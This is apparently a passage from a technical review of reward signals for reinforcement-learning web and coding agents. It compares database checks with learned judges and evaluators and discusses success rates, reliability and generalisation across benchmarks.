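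The check accepts any sequence of actions that leaves the right records in the database and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. For some tasks it also examines the agent's final message. Guy found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, so the agent's reply and individual commands were poor evidence of success. A judge that reads only the reply or the commands would often be wrong on such tasks.

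The average success rate rose by 9.1 points across 507 test tasks. With 20 attempts at each task, luck in individual attempts hardly affects this figure. Even a cautious calculation that treats each task as a single observation gives a standard error of 3.1 points.

The agent mainly became more reliable. The number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The number it solved at least once went from 453 to 446, a difference that could easily be chance. This pattern makes sense because Microsoft had chosen 187 training tasks that the base model solved only some of the time. Training on such tasks mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones.

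Reliability matters for business tasks, and an average success rate can hide inconsistent results. Guy reports that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but solved only 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. For the trained Qwen model, the figures are 60.8% and 21.1%.

The 9.1 points are fewer than OpenWebRL gained from reinforcement learning, but the difference doesn't show that a learned evaluator is the better reward, because the tasks, starting models and length of training also differ. A fair comparison would train one policy on ThinkingBox's database check and another on a judge's verdicts, then test both with the database check. *SWE-RM* does this for coding in a four-way comparison, with unit tests in place of the database check.

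### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Yang and colleagues removed training tasks that overlapped with their three benchmarks, but some websites may appear in both the training data and the benchmarks. The demonstrations came from a set that concentrates on popular sites, and WebVoyager uses 15 popular sites. Reinforcement learning added 13.9 points on WebVoyager and 20.0 on Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 sites. If familiarity with the sites explained the gain, it should have been largest on WebVoyager. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent learned general skills, though the doubts about the judges still apply.

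MiRA's result is narrower because its test covers only five kinds of self-hosted website. The researchers chose this small set partly because it allowed frequent validation during training. If they also used those checks to choose settings or stop training, the final score is somewhat inflated. MiRA beat the fine-tuned model by 16.7 points on GitLab tasks and 21.1 on Reddit tasks. On the shopping site, it reached 28.9%, below the 40.0% of WebRL's released Llama model.

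Descriptions of ThinkingBox conflict on whether its test covers the same domains as its training tasks. According to PyTorchKR, the announcement says the domains are different, while the documentation with the code says they are the same and makes no claim about unfamiliar ones. Microsoft hasn't released the 187 training tasks, so outsiders can't check.

### Critics that have only been used for selection

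Several evaluators have no published results as rewards in reinforcement learning. Wang, Chen and colleagues used the critic they trained on OpenHands data to choose among finished attempts and to select fine-tuning data. Hu and Chong tested SWE-CRITIX on selection and classification. Both papers present reinforcement learning of an agent as a possible use, but neither trained an agent that way. VeriCUA likewise only evaluated finished attempts.

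Selection results are a poor guide to how an evaluator will perform in training. By choosing the best of 32 attempts, the final *SWE-RM* evaluator raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Adding the same evaluator to the test reward when training a different policy produced a gain of three points. An evaluator that helps with selection can even ruin training, as verifier B did.

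Classification scores predict even less. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an earlier evaluator from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776, almost the same as the 0.783 of the *SWE-RM* evaluator. Yet the attempts the SWE-Gym evaluator chose solved 51.2% of the tasks, no better than a single attempt. It could process only 32,000 tokens, so it probably couldn't score many of the longer attempts, a problem the AUC may not reflect.
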